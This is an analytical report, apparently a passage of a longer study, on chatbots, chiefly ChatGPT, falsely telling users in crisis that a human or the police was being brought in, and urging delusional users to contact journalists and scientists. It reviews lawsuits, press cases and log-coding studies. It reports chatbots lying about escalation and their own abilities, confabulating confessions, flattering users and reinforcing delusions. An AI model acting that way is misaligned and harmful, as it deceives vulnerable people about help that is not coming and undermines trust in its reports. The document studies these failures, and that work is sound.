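ChatGPT told Shamblin that a handover was already happening, but it told Enneking what would trigger one. The statement to Enneking was a false escalation claim about the future, which is more dangerous in one respect. When a handover is supposedly under way and no person appears, the user can question it, as Shamblin did in July. But a user who has been told what will summon the police can do it and then assume that they are on their way. He may also think that he has not yet given enough detail, and write more.

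The rule ChatGPT described to Enneking resembled OpenAI's real procedure for threats against other people, which did not cover self-harm. ChatGPT may have applied that procedure to a man who was a danger only to himself. It may also have invented the rule, in which case the resemblance is a coincidence.

Enneking's lawyers stated that there was "no human review system." If they meant that nobody at OpenAI ever read conversations, the statement is too broad, because the company's post of August 2025, the month Enneking died, mentions reviewers who did. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that OpenAI had no practice of sending the police to suicidal users.

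The summary only paraphrases ChatGPT's statement, and the exact wording matters because promising that the police would come is much worse than saying that reviewers sometimes alert them, although a desperate person might hear both the same way. The summary also does not quote the messages from Enneking's last day, so it is unclear whether he asked if anyone was coming or what ChatGPT answered.

Enneking's suit joined the coordinated proceeding, number 5431 in San Francisco Superior Court, on 3 February 2026. The notice on his case page refers to "Hannah's case", apparently by mistake. The suit's claims include wrongful death, defective design and aiding a suicide. OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to the allegation about the police.

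### A suit that contains no such claim

Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt in late March 2025, makes many of the same accusations against GPT-4o. He has bipolar disorder and had come to believe that he was Jesus. His complaint quotes dozens of messages in which ChatGPT affirmed this belief or spoke as God. ChatGPT does not claim in any of the quoted messages that it had alerted OpenAI, the police or a doctor, or that a human was taking over.

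The closest parallel is a promise ChatGPT made to Lines on 22 March while writing as Jesus. It told Lines that he would see Jesus with his own eyes, "Soon." When nobody came, Lines wrote that ChatGPT had broken its promise, and it apologised at length and asked him to go on believing. Lines too was waiting for someone who was not coming, but this was not a false escalation claim as defined here, because the promise was part of his delusion and did not involve a real reporting channel.

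His lawyers do discuss reporting, but they cite claims made by OpenAI, not the chatbot. They argue that the company boasted that it could flag conversations and pass worrying ones to trained people, then failed to do so for Lines. Their source is the August 2025 post, which appeared about five months after his attempt, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI could do in March.

Lines's lawyers allege that ChatGPT encouraged a suicide attempt through weeks of agreement and role-play, with no promise of human help. If that is right, this kind of harm can occur without false escalation claims, which makes their effect in the other two cases harder to isolate.

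### Whether the messages delayed help

A person who believes help is coming has less reason to look for it. He may not call a hotline, emergency services, a parent or a friend. He may stay where he is because he was told to wait. If nobody arrives, he may conclude that he asked for help and nobody cared enough to answer.

This account fits Enneking best, if his lawyers' summary is accurate. He spent hours when another person could have reached him writing to a system that, according to his lawyers, had told him it would bring the police. It is still an inference that he wrote in order to summon them, because people in crisis also describe their plans to chatbots for other reasons. Shamblin did so for most of his last night without any promise that it would bring help.

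For Shamblin the account is less convincing. He had already asked about the message in July and learned that ChatGPT could not bring in a person, so he had good reason not to believe it on 25 July, and his behaviour suggests he did not. After the first handover message, he wrote nothing to the person supposedly joining and did not ask when that person would arrive. He sent his farewell again within seconds, and then four more times.

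His parents' lawyers call the last of these messages a plea and treat the repetition as a sign that he had not made up his mind. He may have been hoping for an answer that would stop him. The transcript also fits another reading, that he was trying to get past the handover text and back to the companion he had been talking to all night, since he stopped repeating himself when the chatbot began praising him again.

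The police could hardly have reached him in the three minutes after the false promise first appeared, but a trained person who really joined the chat could have written to him in that time. Four of the five copies of the message told him to wait instead of giving him a number to call. Kuznia and colleagues asked Laura Marquez-Garrett, one of the family's lawyers, whether he had called the number in the remaining copy. She said it was not clear but, given the timing, "HIGHLY unlikely".

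ChatGPT missed a much larger opportunity in July. When Shamblin asked whether a human could really take over, he was three weeks from his death and his family was trying to reach him. His parents had shown in June that they would send the police to his door if they were worried enough. The exchange may also have taught him that ChatGPT's offers of human help meant nothing, which would have weakened any genuine referral later, though none of his quoted messages confirms this.

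The false handover message was closer to an appropriate reply than anything else ChatGPT wrote in the last quarter of an hour. It told him that he was not alone and that there were people who could help, and the copy with the hotline number added that there was still a path forward. The messages before and after it praised him for going. The handover looks harmful compared with an honest referral but better than ChatGPT's other replies, although it came too late and relied on a lie.

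### Why the filings do not settle causation

The Shamblins' lawyers chose which of several thousand pages to quote from the months before Shamblin's death, and they describe those pages in the language of their legal claims, writing that ChatGPT "goaded" him and acted as a "suicide coach". The transcript of the last night is stronger evidence because it includes long stretches that no lawyer selected, and CNN's reporters reviewed that night's chats themselves. It shows what ChatGPT wrote, but not what Shamblin would have done if ChatGPT had written something else.

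The complaint contains facts that point to other causes. Shamblin had considered suicide in high school. By the end of 2024 he had anxiety and depression, and a doctor prescribed antidepressants. He was hiding from his parents that he had not applied for jobs. His lawyers write that he avoided his family's calls because of this stress, and that ChatGPT then convinced him cutting them off was the best approach. They also blame ChatGPT for the anxiety and depression, but that is the point in dispute.

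These facts do not clear OpenAI, because a product can harm a user because he is vulnerable. The Shamblins' lawyers argue that the design of GPT-4o was a "substantial factor" in his death, a legal test that can be met even when there were other causes.

That argument is so broad that the suit is a poor test of whether the handover message did harm. The lawyers rely on ChatGPT's memory of past chats, its human manner, its flattery, its advice about his family and more than four hours of encouragement on the last night. A jury could find for the Shamblins on any of these grounds without deciding whether the promise of a human made things worse. Enneking's suit could be a better test, because his lawyers tie his actions on the last day directly to what ChatGPT had told him about the police.

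## Press reports of users sent to journalists, companies and scientists

In May 2025 ChatGPT told Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, that it had been manipulating him and that he should alert OpenAI and the press himself. In Joshua Enneking's case, by contrast, his lawyers say ChatGPT led him to expect that a detailed enough message would bring the police.

Torres's story comes from The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025). Kashmir Hill, the technology reporter who wrote it, was one of the people ChatGPT told him to contact. He gave her the transcript of the worst week, which is more than 2,000 pages long.

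### ChatGPT's confession to Torres

Torres had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. Soon after a difficult breakup, he asked it about simulation theory, the idea that the world is a computer simulation. ChatGPT told him he was one of the "Breakers", souls planted in false systems to wake them from the inside. For a week he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he talked to ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day. On its instructions, he stopped taking his sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety drug, took more ketamine, and cut himself off from friends and family.

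His doubts began when he needed $20 to renew his ChatGPT subscription and ChatGPT's suggestions for raising it, which included reciting a script to a co-worker and pawning his smartwatch, did not work. "Stop gassing me up and tell me the truth," he wrote. ChatGPT replied that he had been "supposed to break" and that it had lied to him and manipulated him. At first it claimed to have done this only to him, but when he kept pressing, it said there had been 12 others, none of whom had "fully survived the loop". It claimed to be going through a "moral reformation" and to have committed itself to the truth. It then gave him a plan to expose the deception by alerting OpenAI and telling journalists, including Hill.

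Torres believed the confession, and part of it was accurate, since ChatGPT had told him many false and dangerous things. The rest had no basis, because the text the model was working from contained no information about what had happened to 12 strangers. ChatGPT gave that number only because Torres kept asking. Its claimed moral reformation had not happened either, because a conversation does not retrain the model as it happens. The confession was a confabulation, like the incident report ChatGPT invented for Allan Brooks the same month.

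Jared Moore, a Stanford computer scientist who had tested chatbots as therapists, told Hill that in this exchange ChatGPT was "just still being sycophantic." Torres had demanded a hidden truth, and ChatGPT supplied one that was as dramatic as the story he was trying to leave. To answer honestly, ChatGPT would have had to say that it had made up the Breakers and the false universe, that it knew nothing about other users, and that he should talk to a doctor about the drugs.

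Torres's role in the story hardly changed. ChatGPT had cast him as a chosen soul who would escape a false world, and now it called him "the first to survive it and demand reform" and "the only one who can ensure this list never grows". It was still his only source for the secret, so he still had a reason to keep talking to it, and he was doing so when Hill's article appeared in June. By then he believed that he was corresponding with a sentient AI and that his mission was to stop OpenAI from removing its morality. He had sent an urgent message to OpenAI's customer support and received no reply.

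When Brooks wanted OpenAI held to account, ChatGPT claimed that it had already reported itself, but it told Torres to send the reports himself. Torres could actually do this, because OpenAI had a support address and Hill read her email. Brooks had already seen through his delusion when he asked for a report. Torres had only exchanged one version of his delusion for another, and the messages ChatGPT told him to send were part of the new version.

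### Contacts that ChatGPT proposed

Chatbots propose some of the strange emails that people send about them. In other cases the chatbot only drafted the message, or the user asked it for a name, or the user wrote without any prompting. Press reports often assume that the chatbot told the user to write. The difference matters because only in the first case has the chatbot turned a private belief into a reason to approach a stranger.

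Hill's is the best-documented case of a proposal, since she had Torres's transcript as well as her own inbox. According to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*, she said that ChatGPT had repeatedly suggested her to people caught up in conspiracy thinking or distress. It described her as "empathetic" and "grounded", and as someone who "might actually hold space for the truth behind this, not just the headline". ChatGPT was flattering Hill much as it flattered users. The description also led users to expect that she would believe them, when a reporter's job is to check their claims.

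Hill reported that other technology journalists at the newspaper had received "quite a few" similar messages. The senders believed that ChatGPT had helped them unlock hidden knowledge and then instructed them to blow the whistle. They wrote about AI spiritual awakenings, cognitive weapons, and a plan by technology billionaires to wipe out humanity and keep the planet for themselves. The people who wrote to Hill included a sleepless mother with an eight-week-old baby, a federal employee who expected to lose their job to government cuts, and an entrepreneur curious about AI. The New York Times does not quote ChatGPT's instructions to any of them, so these accounts rely on Hill's summary of what the senders told or showed her.

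ChatGPT also directed users to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Someone who believes that ChatGPT has confessed to a plot might plausibly write to him. He told Hill that the people sending "crank emails" about their discoveries were the tiny fraction of the population most easily pushed around by AI.

In an early 2026 Nautilus interview, *ChatGPT Gave Out My Office Address. Then Someone Showed Up*, Susan Schneider, a philosopher who studies whether AI could be conscious, recalls emails from users in mental health crises who were convinced that their chatbots were alive. Each thought that nobody else was having the same experience. She says that ChatGPT gave users her office location and contact details and repeatedly encouraged some of them to get in touch. One man came to her office, and she was afraid of further harassment. A professor's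 office address is usually public, so ChatGPT probably revealed no secret, but it did encourage people who were already in crisis to contact her. Schneider does not explain how she learned what ChatGPT had told them. The man who came to see her presumably said so, but she has published no chat logs.

A neurologist in Japan, whom the BBC calls Taka, began using ChatGPT to discuss his work in April 2025, and it praised him as a "revolutionary thinker", according to Asia Business Daily's *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading*. He came to believe that he could read minds. One day, on a train, he thought there was a bomb in his backpack. He told the BBC, whose report Hiru News reposted, that ChatGPT confirmed this and told him to leave the bag in a toilet at Tokyo Station and alert the police. The police searched the bag and found nothing.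 Taka shared only some of his chat logs with the BBC, and these begin after he had met the police, so the account of ChatGPT's advice relies on his memory of a day when he was delusional.

Vie McCoy, the chief technology officer of an AI research firm, told Hill that a model should encourage a user to talk to a friend if it detects that the user is breaking with reality. ChatGPT instead told Torres to have "minimal interaction" with people, and eventually sent him to a newspaper reporter he had never met.

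### Messages that a chatbot drafted

Recipients can recognise a chatbot's wording in an email, but they usually can't tell whether a chatbot proposed sending it. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, has received "literally dozens" of very similar emails in a year or two. He says they all treat recursion as a kind of holy grail and are full of excited phrases that language models concocted. Marcus published Hofstadter's reply to one of the senders in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* and added that many people in the field now get such emails regularly.

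Hofstadter's evidence shows that chatbots supplied much of the language in the emails, but not that they suggested writing to him. Self-reference is the subject of his best-known book, so a person who had spent weeks reading about recursion in a chat window could easily have thought of him unaided. Still, dozens of strangers would be unlikely to arrive at the same vocabulary on their own, though each of them probably took it for a personal discovery.

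ChatGPT suggested that Brooks contact the security agencies and wrote documents for him to send them. When a chatbot does both, it removes most of the effort that might have given the user time for second thoughts. The draft also makes the sender harder to help, because a fluent, technical email hides signs of sleeplessness or panic that the person's own words might have shown.

### Users who asked for a name or wrote unprompted

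The clearest press report of a user asking ChatGPT for other people's personal information involves a threat of violence. Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old in Florida with diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, fell in love with a character called Juliet in his ChatGPT conversations. In April 2025 he told his father that OpenAI had killed her. He asked ChatGPT for the personal information of OpenAI's executives and wrote that blood would flow through the streets of San Francisco. Hill does not report how ChatGPT answered. Police later shot and killed Taylor when he charged at them with a knife outside his father's home.

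Taylor wanted to find people so he could take revenge on them, and ChatGPT is not known to have suggested it. His case shows why it matters how a chatbot handles names, even when it proposes nothing. A user who asks how to reach an executive may be a customer with a complaint or someone in Taylor's state of mind, and in a long conversation the model has a lot of text to help it tell which.

It is harder to tell whether ChatGPT prompted the emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the senders described ChatGPT as understanding them as no person ever had and as shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Sam Altman forwarded the messages to a few senior colleagues and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said that this "got it on our radar" as behaviour the company had not seen before. Nothing in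 their account suggests that ChatGPT proposed the emails, and people who have had an astonishing experience with a product may well write to the head of the company unprompted.

These messages were useful as a crude warning, because OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. The March emails predate the update of 25 April that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy, which fits Hill's finding that such experiences began before it. Also in March, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study which found that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This gave the company a second, independent warning. Serious harm to users still continued through the spring and summer, and Brooks and Torres both fell into their delusions in May.

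Some people wrote to an expert because they already suspected something was wrong. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who had warned in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions, received a wave of emails from affected users and their families, according to The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks*. Relatives looking for help have no reason to follow a chatbot's advice about whom to contact. A count of "emails about ChatGPT delusions" that included their requests for help would mix them with messages prompted by the delusions.

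Secondhand accounts of Hill's article make these differences less clear. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT touts conspiracies, pretends to communicate with metaphysical entities* states that ChatGPT tells users to inform OpenAI and "local governments". Hill mentions OpenAI, journalists and experts, but no local governments. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Tells Users to Alert the Media* states that ChatGPT told Taylor that OpenAI had killed Juliet, while Hill reports only that Taylor told his father this. Neither article adds a new case, and neither should count as confirmation of Hill's.

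### Chatbots other than ChatGPT

Nearly every account of a chatbot urging users to contact outsiders concerns ChatGPT. That may be due to its size, some 500 million users in mid-2025, as much as to any special tendency of its models. A similar case involving Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how real names can strengthen a delusion even when the chatbot does not tell the user to write to anyone.

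Adam Hourican, a man in Northern Ireland, spent up to five hours a day talking to Ani, one of Grok's characters. PC Gamer's *A Grok chatbot convinced someone it had become sentient*, which retells the BBC's report, says Ani claimed that it could feel and that xAI was watching the two of them. It named staff who it said had discussed him in meetings, and a company it said was carrying out the surveillance. Hourican searched for the names and found that the employees and the company, a Northern Irish firm, were real, which he took as evidence for Ani's claims.

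Adam Hourican's search was a sensible check, but it could show only that a person worked at xAI, not that this person had ever discussed him. Language models can easily produce real names because their training text contains many of them. Hourican later waited in front of his house with a knife and a hammer for people he believed were coming. He said afterwards that he would have swung the hammer if anyone had been there.

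In 2026 researchers also began to receive emails from AI agents, programs in which a model can use tools such as an email account without a person approving each step. Tom's Guide's *This isn't a Turing test scenario* reports several cases of agents writing to researchers who study them. One agent running on Claude, Anthropic's model, emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin. Futurism quotes another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, who explains such behavior by saying that Claude has in effect been told to play an assistant that is unsure of its own consciousness and curious about the latest papers. Software sent these emails, unlike those that reached Hill and Schneider, and a distressed user need not have been involved. The agents also had a tool that could send messages, which ChatGPT lacked when it claimed to be reporting Brooks's conversation.

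### What a named recipient does to the belief

Hourican's search shows the first harm of naming a real person. A delusion about unseen forces is vague, but a user can look up a real name and find that the person exists. ChatGPT did something similar with Torres when it named a reporter at a famous newspaper who covered exactly this subject. A user may reason that the matter must be serious if such a person ought to know about it. The person named has done nothing at that point and may not know that the user exists.

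Users can also be harmed by getting no reply, which is what most of them should expect. The NESS's *The New Crank Assault on Scientists* (2025), a post on a sceptics' site, describes how, long before the web, people with home-made theories mailed manifestos to random academics, who almost universally ignored them. A chatbot that urges a user to write to scientists is therefore sending that user to people who have learned not to answer. Brooks's fear of surveillance is still the best-documented example of the harm that can follow.

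Schneider wrote to OpenAI while users were contacting her, and she got a reply from a bot. "That's unconscionable when your product is triggering mental health crises," she told Nautilus. If a professor reporting a danger to herself could not reach a person, no conspiracy is needed to explain OpenAI's silence toward Torres either. But Torres believed he was protecting a sentient AI from OpenAI, which gave him more reason than most to read the company's silence as hostile. Hill does not say whether he did.

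A reply can also have the opposite effect, because it brings in someone the chatbot does not control. The mother, the federal employee and the entrepreneur were all convinced when they first contacted Hill, and all later realised that ChatGPT had misled them. Hill credits "later reflection" and does not say that her replies made the difference. Time away from the chat, or sleep, may have helped as much as her replies did.

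Torres got an unusually good response from a reporter, who took him seriously, read his transcript, spoke to his mother and consulted experts, but he still held his beliefs when she published her article. The outside check on Taka was quicker and more decisive, because the police opened the bag, but it did not end his delusions either. He came to feel that ChatGPT was controlling his mind and stopped using it, but the delusions continued, his manic behaviour at home grew worse, and he became convinced that his relatives were going to be killed.

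Taka's case suggests that disproof works poorly once mania has taken hold, whatever started it. It also counts against the idea that the problem is only that users don't get replies, as does an earlier episode in Torres's week. About five days in, he told ChatGPT that he had seen a message advising him to get mental help, which had then disappeared. It is unclear whether the message came from OpenAI's software or from the model. ChatGPT told him that it was "the Pattern's hand", meaning the forces holding him in the simulation. A chatbot can explain away an outside message, just as it can explain silence, as long as the user goes back to it to ask what the message means.

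Replies about AI consciousness are also difficult because the answer is uncertain, whereas an expert could test Brooks's claim about encryption. *Growing reports of conscious AI from chat interactions* announced a public guide that researchers wrote after receiving a rising number of emails from people who thought their AI was conscious. The guide says that today's systems are probably not conscious but that nobody can be certain. This is a fair summary of expert opinion, but a person in a delusional spiral could read it as permission to go on believing. Hofstadter's letter was blunter, and he warned his correspondent that it would "surely be disappointing". There is no record of how the correspondent took it.

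The best evidence that outsiders can help is indirect. Hourican began to come out of his delusion after reading news reports about people with similar experiences. Such reports exist because some users wrote to journalists, at least one of them because ChatGPT told him to. Torres's message did not free him, but it helped produce the kind of article that can help another person recognize what is happening in his own conversations. That depended on Hill's decision to investigate. If she had ignored the message, as most academics ignore manifestos, Torres would have heard from neither her nor OpenAI.

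### What an inbox cannot show

Recipients gave only loose figures, such as quite a few messages, dozens of emails, a rising number or a wave. Even exact figures would not show how many users were involved, because one person can write to many recipients. Brooks alone wrote to dozens of people. Scientists also received unsolicited theories long before chatbots existed, so some of today's senders would have written anyway and used ChatGPT only to tidy their prose.

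The choice of recipients also biases this evidence. Hill covers chatbots for a widely read newspaper, Schneider and Hofstadter write about minds and machines, and Østergaard had predicted the problem. People would write to them even if no chatbot suggested it, and press coverage brings them more mail. Monthly views of Østergaard's 2023 article rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 as reports of delusions spread. Recipients rarely see the conversation behind an email, so they usually cannot tell whether the chatbot proposed the contact.

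The largest gap in the press reports is the users who never wrote to anyone. Yudkowsky raised this possibility when he said that beyond the people sending emails there might be others "being driven more quietly insane in other ways". A user whom ChatGPT urged to warn a government agency may have been too frightened or ashamed to do it, or a relative may have stepped in. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate does not show how many of them ChatGPT had made worse or told to contact someone, but it suggests that the people who wrote to reporters and scientists could be a very small part of those at risk. The conversations themselves are the only record of the advice that exists whether or not the user acted on it.

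## Coded chat logs and interviews with users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed complete logs from the 19 users mentioned at the start, a kind of evidence that an inbox lacks. Jared Moore, the Stanford computer scientist who led the study, had earlier told Hill that ChatGPT's confession to Eugene Torres was still sycophancy. The study did not look for false escalation claims in particular, but one of its categories includes them, along with many other things.

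The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One user's log has 121,415 messages and another's has 125. The median conversation has 14 messages and the longest has 5,067. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

The researchers found participants through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, where Brooks now works. They left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so their percentages do not describe ordinary use. Some participants had already given their logs to reporters, and the researchers thank Brooks for helping to connect them with participants. The 19 participants may therefore include people whose stories the press has told, so adding them to the press cases could count some people twice.

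### The code for misrepresented abilities

The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes, which are labels with written rules for when they apply to a message. There were too many messages to label by hand, so the team used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. For each code, the model read a message and the three before it, then scored from 0 to 10 how well the code fit the message. For most codes, a score of 7 or higher counted as a match.

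The code closest to a false escalation claim applies when a chatbot "claims or implies that it has capabilities or limits that it actually lacks", such as the ability to do physical tasks or read private data. It also covers overstated certainty about things the chatbot could not know and promises it could not keep, such as confidentiality. It excludes claims about things chatbots can do, like searching the internet, and claims too vague to have a concrete meaning.

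ChatGPT's claim to have flagged Brooks's conversation fits this definition, as does the message telling Zane Shamblin that a human was taking over. What ChatGPT reportedly told Joshua Enneking about the police is harder to classify, because it concerned what the company would do more than what the chatbot could do. But the code also covers a chatbot's claim to work while the user sleeps. The codebook's example of a match comes from a sexual role-play in which the chatbot described physical contact with the user. Users in these cases may be badly misled, but they have no reason to think that help is coming.

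None of the 28 codes covers a chatbot urging the user to contact someone outside the conversation. The coding rules also exclude anything the chatbot drafts for the user to send to someone else, so the annotator was supposed to ignore the text of a warning letter to a security agency.

### What the human check does to the figure

Gemini applied the code to 83,342 messages. It marked an average of 36.7% of the chatbot messages in each participant's log, and all 19 participants had at least five marked messages. On its own, the average suggests that chatbots misstated their abilities in more than a third of their replies.

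The researchers checked the labels on 560 messages, 20 for each code. Ten of the 20 were messages Gemini had marked, and ten were chosen at random. Three people rated each message without seeing Gemini's answer, and the majority decided. For misrepresented abilities, Gemini had marked 14 of the 20 messages, and the raters confirmed only five of them, a precision of 36%. The raters found no match among the six unmarked messages, but six are too few to show how often Gemini missed a match.

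If the same precision held throughout the logs, about 30,000 of the 83,342 messages would be real matches. That is roughly 14% of the chatbots' messages, instead of the 40% that Gemini marked. This estimate is very uncertain, because five out of 14 is compatible with a true precision of about 13% to 65%, so the number of real matches could be between 11,000 and 54,000.

The human ratings are not a firm standard either. All three raters agreed on only 12 of the 20 messages. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.38, and the kappa between Gemini and the majority was 0.25. (Elsewhere the paper gives these values as 0.45 and 0.08, with no explanation for the difference.) One chatbot told a user, "I feel your feet on the Earth". Two of the three raters said this was not a match, but Moore and colleagues later commented that it probably should have been,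 so the count of five confirmed messages may be too low.

The finding that every participant received such messages is much more reliable, because most participants had long logs with a great many marked messages, and only a small fraction of those would need to be correctly marked. Nobody has counted how many of the correctly marked messages were false escalation claims, so the 83,342 figure is not a count of false reports, or even a rough guide to one.

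### Replaying the conversations with newer models

In *DelusionEval*, a later study, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used the same code on a smaller set of messages that people had reviewed. They cut the logs into stretches of up to 20 messages and kept those in which reviewers could see the behaviour in question, which left 39 stretches from 14 users for misrepresented abilities. They then gave other models the original conversation up to each of the user's messages and had another model score the new reply.

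GPT-4o misrepresented its abilities in 36.9% of its new replies, compared with 5.1% for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. The rate was 19.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 66.3% for xAI's Grok 4.20. These rates help compare the models but do not show how often users encounter the behaviour, because the researchers chose stretches of conversation that contained it.

The original replies scored 86.0%, far above GPT-4o's score on the same conversations. Part of the gap is due to how the conversations were selected. The rest may come from things the replay left out, such as ChatGPT's system prompt and its memory of earlier chats. The researchers warn that their test may understate the problem in real products.

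The improvement at OpenAI is probably real, because it is large and GPT-5.4 also did better on related codes. But false escalation claims may not have fallen as much. The code is so broad that GPT-5.4 could have stopped claiming to feel a user's feet on the ground while still claiming to have alerted a safety team.

### Misrepresented abilities and longer conversations

Moore and colleagues also examined whether conversations went on for longer after certain messages. For each code, they fitted a regression:

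log(messages remaining) = b₀ + b₁ × (code present) + b₂ × (position in the conversation)

The second term compares messages that match the code with those that do not, and the third accounts for fewer messages remaining near the end of a conversation. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages at the same relative position. The code for misrepresented abilities was among the seven most strongly linked to longer conversations.

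False claims about abilities may keep people talking, since a chatbot that says it is building something overnight gives the user a reason to come back in the morning. But chatbots may also make more such claims in conversations that are already long and strange, or some users may both talk for longer and invite more of these claims, for example through role-play. The regression does not compare each user only with themselves, so differences between users can produce the link between these claims and longer conversations. Gemini's errors make the link even less clear. The paper's conclusion that relational themes "promoted" very long conversations is stronger than this analysis can support.

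The regression is even less informative about false escalation claims. Someone who believes the chatbot has submitted a report may stop writing and wait, which would shorten the conversation. Any such effect would be hard to see in the results because the code also covers other, much more common claims.

### Two users who wanted to tell the authorities

Moore and colleagues also read all the logs and briefly summarized what went wrong in each. In two of the 19, they noted that the user felt a need to take a discovery to the authorities, which in their usage include the media, security bodies and scientific institutions.

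One of these users discussed physics with a chatbot and came to believe, based on its mistaken explanation, that they had invented a way to see into the future. They decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot flattered them for it. The other was convinced they had discovered a new branch of mathematics and built elaborate theories on it. The chatbot compared this user to geniuses and asked to be addressed as an artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as a person in all areas. The summary doesn't identify which authorities the second user had in mind.

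Neither summary states that the chatbot proposed the contact. In the first, the user appears to have made the decision, which the chatbot then praised. These two cases show that plans to contact authorities also arise outside the press reports, but they do not establish that the chatbots urged users to contact outsiders.

Three other participants felt that they were being watched. Brooks's fear of surveillance grew out of his warnings to security agencies, whereas none of the summaries includes both a feeling of being watched and a wish to alert authorities. The summaries are a few sentences long and may leave things out, but they suggest that people can come to feel watched without having contacted anybody.

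Chatbots can also describe powerful outsiders who take a user's discovery seriously, without claiming to have reported anything. One told a user to expect to be interviewed, monitored "a little", eventually trusted and then heavily recruited. Another user showed a chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew as evidence against its claims to be sentient. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having found "something they have worked very hard to suppress".

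### How delusion passes between user and chatbot

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same 19 users' logs to study whether chatbots influence delusions or merely repeat what users tell them. It relied on Gemini's labels for messages that endorse a delusion. Human raters confirmed about three quarters of the labels on chatbot messages and two thirds of those on user messages, a much better result than for labels of misrepresented abilities. By these labels, 28.6% of chatbot messages and 15.3% of user messages endorsed a delusion.

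In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades with every turn. For a user's message, the formula is:

log-odds of delusion = a + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂

Here a is the user's baseline, z₁ is the remaining influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, z₂ is the remaining influence of the user's own, and b₁ and b₂ set the strength of each. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A similar formula predicts the chatbot's messages.

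When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, it fitted the logs much worse. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot that halved in under half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users started weaker but faded more slowly, and was the larger of the two after about two turns.

The strongest influence overall was the chatbot's influence on itself. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would also endorse a delusion, and each message's effect halved in about two and a half turns. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel because the user can set off a delusion and the chatbot then keeps it going.

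This may be relevant to false escalation claims, because ChatGPT seems to have shown the same consistency when it gave increasingly detailed answers about Brooks's report. But the labels mark endorsement of delusions, and nobody has fitted such a model to claims about reporting.

The model also cannot prove that chatbots caused the delusions. It tests whether earlier chatbot messages help predict later user messages beyond what the user's own messages predict. A sleepless night or a quarrel at home could affect both sides of the conversation without appearing in the log. An experiment would show whether chatbots were the cause, but the researchers rightly say that inducing delusions in people for weeks would be unethical.

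### Interviews and clinical reports

Interviews can cover what happened offline. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine members of an online community of people who had been through a spiral. Their poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, reports that the interviews began in November 2025 and lasted 60 to 90 minutes each. By April 2026 they had interviewed 15 people, but the published findings cover the first nine.

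Many participants had started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or joint work on large theories. The chatbot's strong validation sometimes led them to see it as an "intellectual authority". Some then acted on their new beliefs by publicising work done with the chatbot, pursuing patents or contacting outsiders. The published findings don't include how many did each of these things, or whether the chatbot had suggested it.

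Participants also described rejecting the concerns of family members and others. One turned to the chatbot for help with the spiral, saying, "I tried to get it to help me analyze" it. The chatbot was part of the problem, as it was when Brooks asked ChatGPT to report itself.

The interviews agree with the logs, but the two are not independent because, according to Moore and colleagues, the interviewers spoke to many of the same people who appear in the logs. All the interviewees described the experience after coming to see it as harmful, and nine people who had joined the same community may also have learned to describe it in similar terms.

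Clinicians see patients who would never join such a group. Moore and colleagues cite two clinical studies, the first of which, by Pierre and colleagues (2025), described one patient with new psychosis associated with a chatbot. In the second, Olsen and colleagues (2026), including the Danish psychiatrist Østergaard, searched the notes of a large psychiatric service and identified 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed.

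Neither clinical study analysed transcripts, so they offer limited evidence about false escalation claims. A psychiatrist's notes might record that a patient believed OpenAI's staff or the police had been told, but without the chat log the psychiatrist could not tell whether the chatbot had said so or the patient had inferred it. Belief in unseen watchers was also a common feature of delusions long before chatbots. A useful case report would need both the patient's account and the log.

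### Whether supposed confirmation entrenches a belief

The argument that false escalation claims deepen delusions depends on people mistaking a chatbot's statement for independent evidence. Suppose a man gives his theory a one in ten chance of being true, and thinks a security agency would be four times as likely to watch him if it were true. If he learns that he is being watched, he should raise his estimate to about 31%. If his only evidence is a chatbot's statement, and the chatbot would have written the same thing whether or not anyone was watching, he should not raise it at all.

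If a user still believes they have made a discovery, a claim that staff are reviewing the conversation as a "high-severity incident" suggests that somebody with expertise has looked at it and found it serious. A chatbot's praise is easier to discount, since most users know that chatbots flatter.

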